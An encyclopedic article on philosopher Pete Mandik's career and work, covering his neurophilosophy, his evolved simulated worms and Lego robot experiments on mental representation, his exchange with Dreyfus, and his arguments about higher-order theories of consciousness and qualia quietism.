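# Pete Mandik: Career and Work in the Philosophy of Mind

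## Training, university posts and editorial work

Pete Mandik is an American philosopher of mind who teaches at William Paterson University in Wayne, New Jersey. Mandik studies how a physical thing such as a brain, or perhaps a robot, can think about the world and experience it. SUNY Oswego's (2016) announcement of a public lecture by Mandik includes a research statement that places the work where philosophy of mind meets neuroscience, psychology and artificial intelligence. A longer version of the statement, on AbeBooks' author page *Pete Mandik*, lists three main lines of research: explaining consciousness with the help of neuroscience, using artificial life (computer simulations of lifelike processes such as evolution) to study how creatures come to represent their surroundings, and studying representations geared to action and their part in perceiving and thinking.

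A mental representation is a state of a brain or other system that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Someone who believes that a shop is open has a representation of the shop, which is inaccurate if the shop has closed. Stones and puddles do not represent anything, so philosophers want to know what brains have that these things lack.

Phenomenal consciousness is the supposed aspect of an experience that philosophers describe as "what it is like" to have the experience. Qualia are the properties supposed to make up what it is like, such as the felt redness of seeing red. Mandik later came to doubt that such terms have enough content to argue over.

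Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is ultimately physical. According to Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, most contemporary philosophers hold that consciousness is purely physical and believe modern science supports this view. A significant minority prefer dualism (mind and matter are two kinds of thing), idealism (mind is the basic kind) or panpsychism (some form of mind exists throughout nature), partly because it can seem impossible to explain in physical terms what seeing red is like. Mandik is a physicalist, and most of the arguments in Mandik's later work are directed at other physicalists as much as at this minority.

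Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes and effects. On a simple version, pain is whatever state results from bodily damage and leads to wincing, complaint and efforts to make it stop. This definition doesn't mention neurons, so an octopus, whose nervous system is very different from a human's, could be in the same state, and so could a suitably built computer. Many functionalists also concluded that a philosopher could ignore the brain, much as a programmer can ignore a computer's wiring. *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes them as thinking that such "engineering level" details might matter to a clinician but not to a theorist of mind.

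That last step doesn't follow. Even if neurons have no place in the definition of pain or memory, studying them may be the best way to find out which states people have and what those states do. If a certain brain injury regularly destroys one kind of memory and spares another, that is evidence that a theory of mind should distinguish the two, even though common sense treats them as one.

Philosophers who argue this way are doing neurophilosophy, which uses detailed findings of neuroscience as premises in arguments about the mind. The name comes from Patricia Churchland's *Neurophilosophy* (1986), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a major turning point in philosophers' interest in the brain. Churchland opened the book with five chapters that teach neuroscience, then turned to the philosophy, and ended with some 70 pages on three then-current theories of how the brain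 works. She and her husband Paul Churchland were already notorious for eliminative materialism, the view that a mature science of the brain may drop everyday mental categories such as belief.

Mandik's account of neurophilosophy does not require that view. In the abstract of a survey chapter on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their publications, he distinguishes neurophilosophy from other kinds of naturalism (philosophy that takes its lead from the sciences) by its premises, not its conclusions. A physicalist who argues without any empirical evidence is therefore not a neurophilosopher. Two neurophilosophers can read the same experiments and disagree about whether beliefs, or qualia, exist.

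### Education

Mandik earned an associate degree in philosophy from the College of DuPage in Glen Ellyn, Illinois, in 1993, then a B.A. in philosophy from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Mandik's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists the university's highest honors in 1995 and the philosophy department's top award for a graduating senior. Mandik then earned an M.A. in 1997 and a Ph.D. in 2000 from Washington University in St. Louis.

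Mandik earned both graduate degrees in philosophy through the Philosophy-Neuroscience-Psychology Program, which combined philosophical training with work in neuroscience and psychology. Mandik's jobs there included working as a teaching assistant for an introduction to the "mind-brain" that a philosopher, a neuroscientist and a psychologist taught together. In 1999 Mandik was also a member of the psychology department's Attention and Performance Laboratory and a visiting scholar in philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh. A McDonnell Foundation fellowship supported the first year of graduate study and one later year.

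William Bechtel, a philosopher of science who was directing the program by 2001, supervised Mandik's dissertation, *Objective Subjectivity*. It dealt with egocentric representation (placing things by their relation to oneself, as in "to my left") and allocentric representation (placing them independently of oneself, as in "north of the river").

Two papers from these years won the William James Prize, which the Society for Philosophy and Psychology gives for the best paper by a graduate student. The 1998 winner, *Action and Experience*, was about motor control and spatial qualia. The title of a German version published the same year gives motor control a "constitutive role" in producing spatial qualia, meaning that the control of movement is part of what makes up the felt spatial side of experience. The 2000 winner, *Physical Subjectivity*, was about points of view "from the brain's eye view",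 and a chapter with nearly the same title appeared in print a year later. The student work was already using neuroscience to connect representation and consciousness, the two subjects of Mandik's later career.

### William Paterson University

Mandik received a doctorate in 2000 and joined William Paterson as an assistant professor the same year, becoming an associate professor in 2005 and a full professor in 2011. Mandik chaired the philosophy department from 2005 to 2011, became chair again in 2017, and still held the post in June 2020. In July 2023, the philosophy news site Daily Nous identified Mandik as a professor at William Paterson when introducing Mandik's guest post *Philosophy Through Comics*.

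Much of Mandik's early work there was interdisciplinary, as it had been in St. Louis. Mandik coordinated the Cognitive Science Laboratory from 2000 to 2008, advised a student cognitive science research group from 2000 to 2009, and directed the undergraduate Cognitive Science Honors Track from 2005 to 2008. Mandik's papers on simulated creatures with evolved neural networks also date from these years. One version of Mandik's honors introduction to philosophy was part of a "Mind/Brain" cluster with courses in general psychology and in anatomy and physiology. Mandik also held an adjunct post in the psychology department in 2010 and 2011, and lists one course there, on the psychology of consciousness.

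Mandik's philosophy courses range from logic and ethics to a special topic on theories of consciousness. Two of them, *Philosophy and Science Fiction* and *Philosophy of the Future*, are closer in subject to the later papers on robots and mind uploading. In May 2011 Mandik taught neurophilosophy for a week to doctoral students in neuroscience at the Champalimaud Center for the Unknown in Lisbon. But most of this teaching was at a public university whose philosophy department teaches undergraduates, which partly explains why so many of Mandik's books are textbooks.

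### Work with William Bechtel

Mandik, a student of Bechtel's, got a first editorial job out of graduate school, as publication editor of *Philosophical Psychology* from 1997 to 2000. Bechtel edited the international journal. The contributor notes on The Portobello Bookshop's page for *Philosophy and the Neurosciences* list Bechtel as the journal's editor, chair of philosophy at Washington University, and director of its joint program at the time of that book. The journal was one of the places where philosophers and psychologists published for each other, and two of Mandik's early articles appeared there, in 1999 and 2001.

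The larger product of the collaboration was the anthology itself, *Philosophy and the Neurosciences* (2001), which Mandik edited with Bechtel, Jennifer Mundale and Robert Stufflebeam. Mundale and Stufflebeam, like Mandik, had studied with Bechtel in St. Louis. Mandik introduced the first part, on the foundations of neurophilosophy, and with Bechtel and Mundale wrote its opening chapter, *Philosophy Meets the Neurosciences*, which brings the two fields together for readers who may know only one. Three chapters on the science follow. John Daugman writes on the metaphors that have shaped theories of the brain, Mundale on neuroanatomy, and Bechtel and Stufflebeam on the instruments and techniques researchers use to get evidence about the brain.

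It makes sense to put that material first, because a philosopher who uses findings about the brain as premises has to know how reliable they are. For example, a brain scan that shows a region "lighting up" during a task usually records changes in blood flow, and it takes further argument to show what the region does. The anthology then moves to particular abilities, beginning with language. The first reading in that part is by Paul Broca, the nineteenth-century French surgeon who connected the loss of speech with damage to one area of the brain.

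Schmidt-Felzmann, reviewing *Philosophy and the Neurosciences* for Metapsychology, called it an introduction for people who already know some philosophy of mind or neuroscience, preferably both. The reviewer also noted how much of the book the editors had written themselves. Both remarks suggest that in 2001 the field still had a small audience and no settled body of classic papers for an anthology to collect.

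### The philosophy and neuroscience movement

In 1999 the philosopher Kathleen Akins won a million-dollar fellowship and used it to start the McDonnell Project in Philosophy and the Neurosciences, based at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Mandik joined as a junior member in 2000 and was co-director from 2004 to 2006. The project gave Mandik two research grants, 10,000 Canadian dollars in 2000 for work on objective and subjective representation in the brain and 15,000 in 2005. Members also met to present unfinished work. Mandik spoke at the 2001 meeting about simulated stick creatures with evolved neural networks, and at the 2003 meeting, on Heron Island in Australia, about consciousness and two kinds of spatial representation.

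In June 2005 Mandik helped organize two events for the project at the California Institute of Technology: a workshop for early-career researchers and a public conference, *Neurophilosophy: The State of the Art*.

An earlier conference, which Akins and the philosopher Andrew Brook organized at Carleton University in Ottawa in 2002, led to the book *Cognition and the Brain* (2005). Mandik contributed a chapter on representation and action and wrote the introduction with Brook. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought the papers were of high quality but did not accept the book as a "comprehensive overview". The reviewer thought the book showed philosophers defending their favored views on current topics, and was better described as the "snapshot" of current work that Brook and Mandik had promised in the introduction.

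Brook and Mandik also wrote a survey of the field, *The Philosophy and Neuroscience Movement* (2007). They describe a movement with two aims. One is to apply neuroscience to traditional philosophical problems, such as how people perceive things and form beliefs. The other is to apply philosophical methods to problems within neuroscience, where researchers sometimes need to clarify a concept before an experiment can settle anything. They date the movement's start to about twenty-five years earlier, which would be some years before Churchland's *Neurophilosophy* gave it a name and a program.

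Mandik and John Bickle, another philosopher of neuroscience, wrote the original 1999 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the philosophy of neuroscience. A 2012 revision added Anthony Landreth as an author. A later version presents the subject as one result of philosophy of science becoming more "local", as philosophers who once wrote about scientific practice in general have turned to puzzles that belong to a single science.

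Members of the movement, including Mandik, who was also an organizer, wrote its history in the encyclopedia, the survey and the anthology. Their accounts are good evidence of what neurophilosophers were trying to do, but their judgment of how much the movement changed the rest of philosophy needs more caution. As a small example, the reviewer of the 2005 volume wanted more than the book delivered.

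Mandik also wrote or co-wrote about thirty entries for a dictionary of the philosophy of mind that Chris Eliasmith edited on the web in the late 1990s. They include physicalism, qualia and the silicon chip thought experiment, in which chips replace a person's neurons one by one. From 2006 to 2015 Mandik co-edited a series of online sessions where philosophers of mind could discuss papers before publication. Mandik also looked after the philosophy of neuroscience section of PhilPapers, a large index of philosophical writing, from 2009 to 2015.

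### Textbooks, comics and a newsletter

Mandik wrote *Cognitive Science: An Introduction to the Mind and Brain* (2006) with Daniel Kolak, William Hirstein and Jonathan Waskan for students of the field, which combines psychology, neuroscience, philosophy and artificial intelligence. His *Key Terms in Philosophy of Mind* (2010) is a reference book that introduces the subject and then covers terms, thinkers and texts in separate parts, so a student can look up "functionalism" without reading a chapter on the mind-body problem. Chinese and Persian editions followed in 2016.

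Of Mandik's books, *This Is Philosophy of Mind* (2013) is the one to read in full. Ellibs describes the first edition as a book for students early in their studies that covers topics including the mind-body problem, artificial intelligence, free will and consciousness. It came with a companion blog. The 288-page second edition came out in October 2022, according to The Nile. Mandik treats artificial intelligence as a standard topic in the philosophy of mind, alongside much older ones, both in the book and in his research papers.

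Mandik has also drawn and written *Mind Chunks*, a monthly philosophy comic for Daily Nous, since 2015. His newsletter, *Drawn to the Void*, mixes philosophy of mind with surreal comics and cosmic horror. Reletter's page for the newsletter shows new issues in 2026.

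## Mental representation in brains and simulated creatures

Someone sitting in a café might think the door is to their left and the river is north of the café. If they turn their chair around, the thought about the door becomes false, because the door is now to their right, but the thought about the river stays true. The thought about the door is an egocentric representation, and the thought about the river is an allocentric one.

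Animal brains seem to use both allocentric and egocentric representations. A place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is in one part of its surroundings, so its activity represents an allocentric location. In monkeys, cells in the lateral intraparietal area, toward the back of the brain, respond to where a thing is relative to the eye, which is an egocentric location. Brain damage can destroy one way of navigating and spare the other. If researchers move a trained rat to a new starting point in a maze, a healthy rat takes the most direct route to the target, while a rat with a damaged hippocampus tries to repeat the route it learned.

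In *Objective Subjectivity* (2000), the dissertation he wrote under Bechtel, Mandik used this distinction to explain how a physical thing could have a point of view. A scientific description of a brain is the same whoever gives it, but each person seems to have experiences from a particular standpoint. Some philosophers conclude from this that a physical description must leave something out.

Mandik (2001), in *Mental representation and the subjectivity of consciousness*, argued that the representations in sensory experience have points of view in much the same way that pictures do. A photograph of a house shows roughly where the camera was, even though the camera isn't in the photograph. The photograph's point of view consists of ordinary spatial relations between the camera and the house. On this account, a representation has a point of view if its content includes the relation between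 a thing and whoever is representing it. The cells in the monkey's brain fit this description because they carry information about where a thing is in relation to the monkey's eye.

Mandik used the account to answer the knowledge argument against physicalism, which imagines a person who knows every physical fact about seeing red but has never seen it. If experiences are representations with a point of view, this person may lack only a way of representing red, not knowledge of a nonphysical fact. But a security camera's pictures also have a point of view, and few people think the camera experiences anything. So the account may explain why experience has a point of view, but it isn't enough to explain why experience exists. Mandik later came to doubt that consciousness is subjective in the usual philosophical sense, as he argued in *The Neurophilosophy of Subjectivity*.

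### Evolving creatures that find food

All of this assumes that brain cells represent things. Many philosophers explain representation by function. A state represents edges, for example, if it has the function of being caused by edges, and on many versions it has that function because of natural selection. But nobody can watch a real brain evolve, and even a rat's brain is too complicated to trace how each signal affects behavior. A simulated creature can be simple enough for researchers to understand completely. This mattered to Mandik because of what he called the economy problem, which is that a theory has to show that the states it counts as representations can play that role in a whole organism.

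Neuroethology is the study of how nervous systems produce animals' natural behavior. In *Synthetic neuroethology* (2002), Mandik applied it to simulated animals. Computation plays three roles in the paper. Mandik asks whether computation and mental representation are the best way to understand how physical systems come to have minds, he uses a computer to carry out a thought experiment too complicated to work through in one's head, and he uses simulated neural networks as models of real nervous systems. He evolved creatures that swim or walk to food, and concluded that the evolution of such simple behavior is "computational and representational through and through."

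A simulation alone can't establish this. A computer can simulate a falling rock, but that doesn't show that rocks compute. The argument depends on what the creatures' networks have to do to find food.

Rodney Brooks and Randall Beer, who worked on robots and artificial intelligence, had argued from simple cases that intelligent behavior is possible without representations. In *Evolving artificial minds and brains* (2007), Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin also started with the simplest behavior they could find, but they chose one that seemed to require representations. This was chemotaxis, or movement toward or away from a chemical.

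Chemotaxis is fairly easy for a creature with a sensor on each side. The sensor nearer the food is more active and can drive the muscles that turn the creature that way. With only one sensor, food on the left and food on the right produce the same reading. Mandik and colleagues compare this to being in thick fog, where a person can tell how thick the fog is but not in which direction it thins out. After walking for a while, the person can compare the fog now with the fog a minute ago and decide whether to turn around. A creature with one sensor could do the same only if it kept some record of the earlier reading.

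Mandik had already evolved creatures that did this and reported them in *Varieties of Representation in Evolved and Embodied Neural Networks* (2003). According to the summary in his *Action-Oriented Representation* (2005), a creature's single sensor sent its signal to the steering part of the network through two channels. One channel passed through more neurons, so its signal arrived late and served as a memory. If the current reading was higher than the delayed one, the creature was probably heading toward food and should continue; if it was lower, the creature should turn around. The bacterium *E. coli* uses a similar strategy.

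The 2007 simulations were modeled on a real animal, the tiny worm *C. elegans*. It has four chemical sensors, two in the head and two in the tail, but seems to navigate as if it had one. It can still follow a chemical after losing the tail sensors, and the two in the head are too close together to register much of a difference. Thomas Ferrée and Shawn Lockery had built a five-neuron model of the worm and worked out the rule that it followed. In simplified form:

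turning rate = b + a₀C + a₁(dC/dt) + a₂(d²C/dt²) + …

Here C is the local concentration of the chemical, dC/dt is its rate of change, b is a constant tendency to turn one way, and the a's are fixed weights. With only b and the C term, the simulated worm went in circles. When Ferrée and Lockery added the rate-of-change term, it moved up the gradient, even without the C term.

Mandik and colleagues thought this rule left out how the neurons calculate the rate of change. They proposed that recurrent connections, which feed a network's activity back into it, act as a short-term memory. To test the idea, they built worms in Framsticks, a program that simulates physics and Darwinian selection. Each worm's network had one part that sent a regular wave to the swimming muscles and another that steered, using one sensory neuron, three neurons in between and one output neuron.

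The researchers designed the bodies and wiring by hand and let only the strengths of the connections mutate. Selection favored worms that traveled farthest over a lifetime, so a worm had to swim fast and stay alive by finding food. The researchers compared worms with a sensor and recurrent connections, "blind" worms with recurrent connections but no sensor, and worms with a sensor but a feed-forward network, in which signals travel in only one direction. They evolved four populations of each kind for 240 million steps of the program.

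Worms with both a sensor and recurrent connections did best. They swam up the gradient and stayed near the peak, as real worms do, and they lived longer because they found food. The blind worms evolved to swim fast but ate only what they bumped into. A sensor gave the feed-forward worms no advantage.

These results support the idea that a one-sensor worm needs some trace of the past. They are weaker evidence that the recurrent connections in these worms store earlier concentrations. Mandik and colleagues inferred this storage from the demands of the task and from which worms succeeded. They did not report measuring whether signals inside the evolved networks tracked past concentrations, and they gave no statistical test for the comparison, which had only four populations of each kind. Recurrence is also only one way to keep a trace of the past, since the 2003 creatures used a delayed signal.

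### From information to representation

Even if the worm's internal signals track present and past concentrations, philosophers disagree about what would make them representations. Some appeal to information, and say that a state represents something by reliably correlating with it through a causal connection. Others appeal to isomorphism, a one-to-one mapping between two sets that preserves the relations among their members. For example, the heights of the mercury in a thermometer map onto temperatures, with greater heights matching higher temperatures.

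Mandik and colleagues argue that simple creatures need both information and isomorphism. The worm's sensory and memory states can guide it to food only because they carry information about chemical concentrations. Evolution is very unlikely to produce states that carry this information without an isomorphism, because neural activity and chemical concentration both come in degrees. If one level of activity can indicate a certain concentration, a slightly higher level can indicate a slightly higher concentration.

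This is plausible for worms, but isomorphism may be too easy to find. Mandik and colleagues accept that even the numbers on a sports team's shirts are isomorphic to the players, although a higher number doesn't mean a bigger player. Morgan raises a related problem for theories that rely on shared structure. Plants also contain structures that correspond to their surroundings, so even if these count as representations, they aren't distinctively mental. Similarly, Mandik's simulations might show that worms represent concentrations without showing that worms have minds.

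The account also has difficulty with thoughts about things that don't exist. No brain state can carry information about a golden mountain, since there isn't one. Mandik and colleagues suggest that a thought "about" a golden mountain may have no content and affect behavior only through its physical properties. That is hard to accept, because people seem able to think about golden mountains and to tell them apart from unicorns. If that answer fails, they fall back on the claim that such thoughts play no part in the simplest kinds of cognition, which their account is meant to cover.

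Evolution also limits what a creature can represent. A worm, for example, may represent the concentration of a chemical and very little else. In *Selective Representing and World-Making* (2002), Mandik and Andy Clark, a philosopher who had served on his dissertation committee, argued that selective representing is compatible with realism, according to the abstract on PhilPeople. On this view, the few features a creature represents can still be real, so its species need not live in a world of its own making.

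### Perception that depends on action

The worm's sensory states represent things that cause them. In *Action-Oriented Representation*, Mandik argued that a state can also represent something that it causes. He began with cases where the information reaching the senses doesn't determine what a person perceives. For example, people looking at certain drawings see an illusory contour, an edge where the page is blank. A common explanation is that the brain reuses cells that originally served to detect real edges, and researchers have found cells in monkeys' visual cortex that respond to both real and illusory edges.

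That explanation is harder to apply when perception depends on what the perceiver does. Paul Bach-y-Rita developed a device that converts images from a head-mounted camera into touches on the abdomen or back. Blindfolded people and people blind from birth learned to recognize faces and objects with it, and stopped noticing the tingling on their skin. One user ducked when someone else zoomed the camera in, because objects seemed to be approaching. But people who couldn't control the camera never reported perceiving objects out in front of them. Some theorists, including Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, hold that seeing is a way of exploring the world and doesn't need to be explained by an internal representation.

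Mandik replies that the brain also represents its own actions. If a state can represent something because its function is to be caused by that thing, then a state can also represent something because its function is to cause it. A command to move the eye left represents a leftward movement, and so does an efference copy, which is a copy of the command that the brain keeps for its own use. Mandik calls these action-oriented representations. The brain can combine them with sensory input to determine what the input alone cannot.

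The best evidence for this in humans comes from eye movements. Someone who gently pushes an eyeball with a finger sees the scene jump, but the scene stays still when the eye makes a larger movement by itself. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century that the brain uses efference copies to correct for its own eye movements, and a finger on the eyeball produces no such copy. Conversely, people with paralyzed eye muscles see the scene shift when they try to move their eyes, although nothing has moved.

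Mandik also built a Lego robot, Tanky Jr., to show that efference copies could replace sensory feedback. The robot swung its one light sensor to each side, compared the readings, turned toward the brighter side and rolled forward a little. In one version, touch sensors registered when the light sensor had reached each side. In the other, the robot used a record of the commands it had sent to its motor. The two versions worked equally well.

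This solution was harder to evolve. Radar, a creature in the 2003 paper, had four limbs and scanned for food by swinging a single sensor from side to side. Its steering network received the food signal along with either feedback from the scanning muscle or an efference copy. Several populations evolved to use the additional input, but they did not consistently and significantly outperform creatures that had only the food signal. Mandik thought the problem was that Radar had no memory to store the left reading until the right one arrived. As of 2005, he had not tried a version with memory. The creatures with delayed signals had succeeded, but they didn't scan from side to side or use efference copies, so they offer only indirect support for the claim that action-oriented representations can evolve.

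Clark and Jesse Prinz, another member of the dissertation committee, had raised a concern about theories that tie perception closely to action, because evidence from neuroscience suggests that one visual pathway mostly guides action while another mostly supports conscious perception. Mandik answered that he claimed only that action sometimes contributes to what people perceive, not that it makes perception conscious. He also cited evidence that the action pathway does influence conscious perception.

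### The exchange with Dreyfus

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to explaining skill by representations at all. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and on what it is like to be good at something. A novice driver follows rules, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour, while an expert responds directly to the road. An expert tennis player senses whether the swing is getting closer to what the situation calls for, without picturing the correct racket angle and aiming for it. Dreyfus compared this to a soap bubble, which becomes round because of local forces on the film, although nothing in the film represents a sphere.

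Dreyfus admitted that this can sound like magic, because in the game of "hot" and "cold" the person giving the clues knows where the goal is, even though the searcher doesn't. He found a possible mechanism in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work. On Freeman's theory, experience shapes the brain's connections so that its activity tends to settle into certain patterns, like a ball rolling into a valley. This tendency could guide the player's arm without any representation of where the swing should end up. Dreyfus allowed that one could call such a pattern a representation, but only in a very weak sense.

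Mandik and Rick Grush, who had also served on the dissertation committee, replied the same year in *Representational Parts*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they argued that the skills Dreyfus describes do involve representations. They also addressed the objection that their notion of representation is too weak because it covers only some overall state of the organism and so explains nothing in particular. They answered that the representations they had identified are parts of a person and help explain what the person does.

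The worm simulations show why parts matter, because Mandik and colleagues could leave out the sensor or the recurrent connections and see what the worms could no longer do. Such a test would be much harder to run on the overall state of a brain.

Even so, the worms don't refute Dreyfus. Much like the searcher in the game, a worm with one sensor needs a trace of how "hot" it was a moment ago, but it doesn't need to represent where the food is. Dreyfus could be right that skilled action doesn't require a representation of the goal, even if Mandik is right that the worm represents concentrations. Dreyfus also accepted that activity left over from earlier inputs can affect how a network responds to new ones. The remaining disagreement is about whether that activity represents the past or is merely an effect of it.

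Dreyfus (2002) returned to the subject in the same volume of the journal with *Refocusing the question*, which asks whether skillful coping can do without propositional representations or brain representations. The distinction matters here because Mandik's account of the worms doesn't require propositional representations, which have the kind of content a sentence has. Cappuccio and Wheeler later used the idea of action-oriented representation against Dreyfus. They argued that his account can't explain how skilled people sometimes transform the background against which they act, partly because it avoids representations.

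## Consciousness, from higher-order theories to qualia quietism

In 2009, Mandik came to doubt that experience is subjective in a narrow sense of the word. In *The Neurophilosophy of Subjectivity*, he calls an experience subjective if the only way to know what it is like is to have it. He could deny that experiences are subjective in this sense without denying that people have them.

Two well-known arguments rely on the claim. Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that humans could never know what it is like to be a bat, however much they learned about bats' bodies and behavior. Frank Jackson's knowledge argument, presented in 1982, concerns Mary, who has never seen red. Jackson reasoned that if she learns something new when she first sees it, then some facts are not physical.

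Few philosophers would expect a new shade of gray or a 17-sided polygon to surprise Mary, so the claim can't be that knowing about an experience requires having had exactly that experience. Mandik therefore weakens it to the claim, which he labels K+, that there is at least one type of experience that nobody can know about, in the relevant sense, without having had a relevantly similar one.

Some physicalists accept this and explain it with phenomenal concepts, which a person can acquire only by having the relevant experience. Just as someone with no concept of dark matter can't have beliefs about it, Mary can't have the relevant belief about seeing red until she has the phenomenal concept.

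To explain what such a concept would be in a brain, Mandik borrows from the neuroscientists Antonio and Hanna Damasio, who proposed that the brain contains convergence zones, groups of neurons that receive signals from several regions and send signals back. On this model, acquiring a concept means changing the strengths of certain connections. Seeing red things might be the usual way to change them, but signals from other convergence zones could perhaps do the same. Daniel Dennett had imagined a more fanciful case, Swamp Mary, whose brain is struck by lightning and ends up in exactly the state that seeing a red rose would have produced. Mandik considers the claim that only experience can produce the concept a bold empirical guess about how human brains are wired. But he had no example of anyone acquiring a color concept in another way, so his argument shows only that K+ is unproven.

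Mandik also gave up part of his 2001 account of points of view. He had suggested that a sensory state might be the only possible representation of some properties, much as one half of a torn Jell-O box is the only thing that detects the shape of the other half. In 2009 he pointed out that he could put one half in his pocket and later find it by touch, and that a stranger could refer to it as the largest thing in his pocket last Wednesday. In the same way, Smith can refer to "the properties that Jones's senses detect" without having Jones's senses. This seems inadequate, because calling a taste "whatever Jones is tasting" doesn't tell anyone how it tastes. Mandik replies that a longer description might.

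Paul Churchland's work suggested a source for the longer description. Churchland identified color sensations with patterns of activity in the visual system, and used a model of that system to predict afterimages in colors that no surface could have, such as a yellow as dark as black. Mandik compares two people who have seen all the ordinary colors but none of these afterimages. Larry, who knows nothing of the neuroscience, would be surprised by a pitch-dark yellow. "Hyperbolic Mary" knows the neuroscience and has predicted the experience, so she has much less reason to be surprised.

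A defender of K+ can reply that Hyperbolic Mary has seen ordinary yellow and black, while the original Mary has seen no colors at all. Yellow and black may be similar enough to give Hyperbolic Mary what she needs, with the theory telling her how to combine them. Mandik concludes only that denying subjectivity is at least as well supported as reducing it to something in the brain, and perhaps better.

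The same chapter outlines his theory that a conscious state is a pair of representations at different levels that influence each other. The theory allows one of them to represent the person's own mind but doesn't require it. For example, visual information passes from the eye through a series of brain areas, and later areas also send signals back. Researchers who stimulated the brain magnetically found that activity in V5, an area that responds to motion, produced conscious perception of motion only if signals could return to V1, an earlier area. Other researchers found that the brains of anesthetized animals responded to stimuli but showed no such feedback.

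### The Unicorn argument

Higher-order thought theorists do think consciousness requires a representation of the person's own mind. David Rosenthal, the best known of them, holds that a mental state is conscious when one has a suitable thought that one is in that state. A driver deep in conversation might see a red light and brake without consciously seeing it. She would see it consciously if she also thought that she was seeing a red light. The theory's main appeal is that it explains a plausible principle, which Mandik calls Transitivity: a state is conscious only if one is conscious of it.

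Fred Dretske and Michael Tye defended a first-order theory, on which no thought about the experience is necessary. The redness of a tomato becomes a phenomenal property when an experience represents it in the right way. Mandik (2009), in *Beware of the Unicorn*, argued that both theories fail for the same reason. In simplified form, the argument against Rosenthal is:

1. Relations hold only between things that exist.
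2. People can represent things that don't exist, such as unicorns.
3. So representing something is not a relation to that thing.
4. If being represented were a property of things, it would consist in such a relation.
5. So there is no property of being represented.
6. So a state's being conscious can't consist in its being represented.

The argument against Dretske and Tye has the same steps, with "phenomenal" in place of "conscious" at the end.

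One could object that unicorns exist in other possible worlds, so thinking of a unicorn does relate the thinker to something. Mandik then changes the example to square circles, which exist in no possible world.

Mandik uses the idiom "kick the bucket" to explain why a fact about unicorns should matter to thoughts about real things. A person can kick the bucket when there is no bucket around, so kicking the bucket, in the sense of dying, is not something one does to a bucket. That remains true even if the person is kicking a real bucket when they die. Similarly, someone thinking about a coffee cup may be holding it, and the thought and the cup will stand in many relations to each other. But Mandik sees no basis for picking out one of these as the relation of representing, unless one assumes from the start that representing is a relation.

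A higher-order theorist could answer that thoughts about one's own mind are special in having content only if the state they are about exists, so nobody could have a higher-order thought about a missing state. Mandik replies that such thoughts would have to be about their objects directly, however the thinker conceives of them. Suppose that seeing red is a certain pattern of activity in visual area V4. Jones's thought that he is seeing red would then be the thought that he has this pattern in V4, and his experience would seem to him to be brain activity. Mandik allows that Paul Churchland's experiences may seem that way to him, but Jones may know no neuroscience.

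Another reply is that the higher-order thought is enough for consciousness. A person need only represent herself as seeing red, whether or not the first-order state exists. This avoids the Unicorn argument because it doesn't require a property of being represented. Mandik objects that it gives up the theory's main motivation. Transitivity was meant to explain what makes a mental state conscious, and a state that doesn't exist can't be conscious.

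In a third and perhaps better reply, a higher-order theorist could say that a state is conscious when it has the right causal connection to a thought about it. Mandik's own account of the simulated worms relied partly on causal connections between their internal states and the chemical. He accepts that representation may depend on relations to existing things, and denies only that any of these is the relation of representing. The theorist may need only a relation of the kind he accepts. But "conscious" would then name a causal relation, and the theorist would have to explain why that relation makes one conscious of anything.

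Mandik also directed the argument at self-representational theories, which hold that a conscious state represents itself. The science and philosophy website Closer To Truth attributes such a theory to Mandik on its page *Mandik's Qualia Quietism*, but that is hard to reconcile with this paper.

### Work with Richard Brown

In October 2010, Mandik discussed higher-order theories on the website Philosophy TV with Richard Brown, a philosopher at LaGuardia Community College in New York. In 2012 they published a joint paper, *On Whether the Higher-Order Thought Theory of Consciousness Entails Cognitive Phenomenology*. Mandik's CV lists a presentation of it in Austin, Texas, the following March.

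Cognitive phenomenology is the supposed "what it is like" of thinking. Most philosophers who use the phrase agree that there is something it is like to taste coffee. They disagree about whether there is also something it is like to think that 17 is a prime number, apart from any words or images that accompany the thought.

Higher-order thought theory seems to favor the view that thinking has a feel of its own. On the theory, there is something it is like to see red because one has a suitable thought about seeing red. A thought also becomes conscious when one has a suitable thought about it. If the higher-order thought is enough in the case of seeing, it is hard to say why it wouldn't be enough in the case of thinking. A defender could say that higher-order thoughts have this effect only when they are about sensory states. But then the feel depends partly on something about sensory states,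 when the theory was supposed to explain it by the higher-order thought. This gives the theory's supporters a reason to reconsider whether thinking has a feel of its own, and those who are sure it has none a reason to doubt the theory.

Brown and Mandik also made a podcast about philosophy and science, *SpaceTimeMind*, from March 2014 to October 2015. In April and May 2020, Mandik was a guest on two episodes of Brown's *Consciousness Live!*

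### Illusionism and qualia quietism

In all these debates, Mandik had used phrases such as "phenomenal character" much as other philosophers did. In 2016, in an issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* about illusionism, he argued that philosophers should stop using them. Illusionism is the view that experiences have no phenomenal properties but seem to people to have them.

*Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish 2016) introduced illusionism by comparing consciousness to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects with the mind. Scientists who met someone with this apparent power could revise physics to allow for it, explain it by known forces, or look for the trick. Radical realists about phenomenal consciousness, such as dualists, take the first approach, and most physicalists take the second. Illusionists take the third, and try to explain why introspection represents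 complicated physical states as having simple, private feels.

In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism* (2016), Mandik wrote that he would side with illusionism if radical realism were the only alternative. Like Frankish, he was happy to talk about experience and consciousness in functional terms and did not want to assert that experiences have phenomenal properties. But he didn't think "phenomenal" meant enough for anyone to investigate why experiences seem phenomenal.

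"Phenomenal" is a technical term, but philosophers don't introduce it with a definition, as mathematicians would. They offer other terms, such as "qualitative," "feely" and "what it's like," and explain these terms only by one another. "Qualitative" can't just mean "having qualities," since everything has qualities. "Feely" can't have its ordinary meaning either, because people feel heat and texture but not the difference between blue and green. "What it's like" is an ordinary phrase, but Mandik doubts that it has the technical meaning in ordinary use. Pop singers mention what it's like to fall in love, but they don't seem to be ascribing a peculiar kind of property to a mental state.

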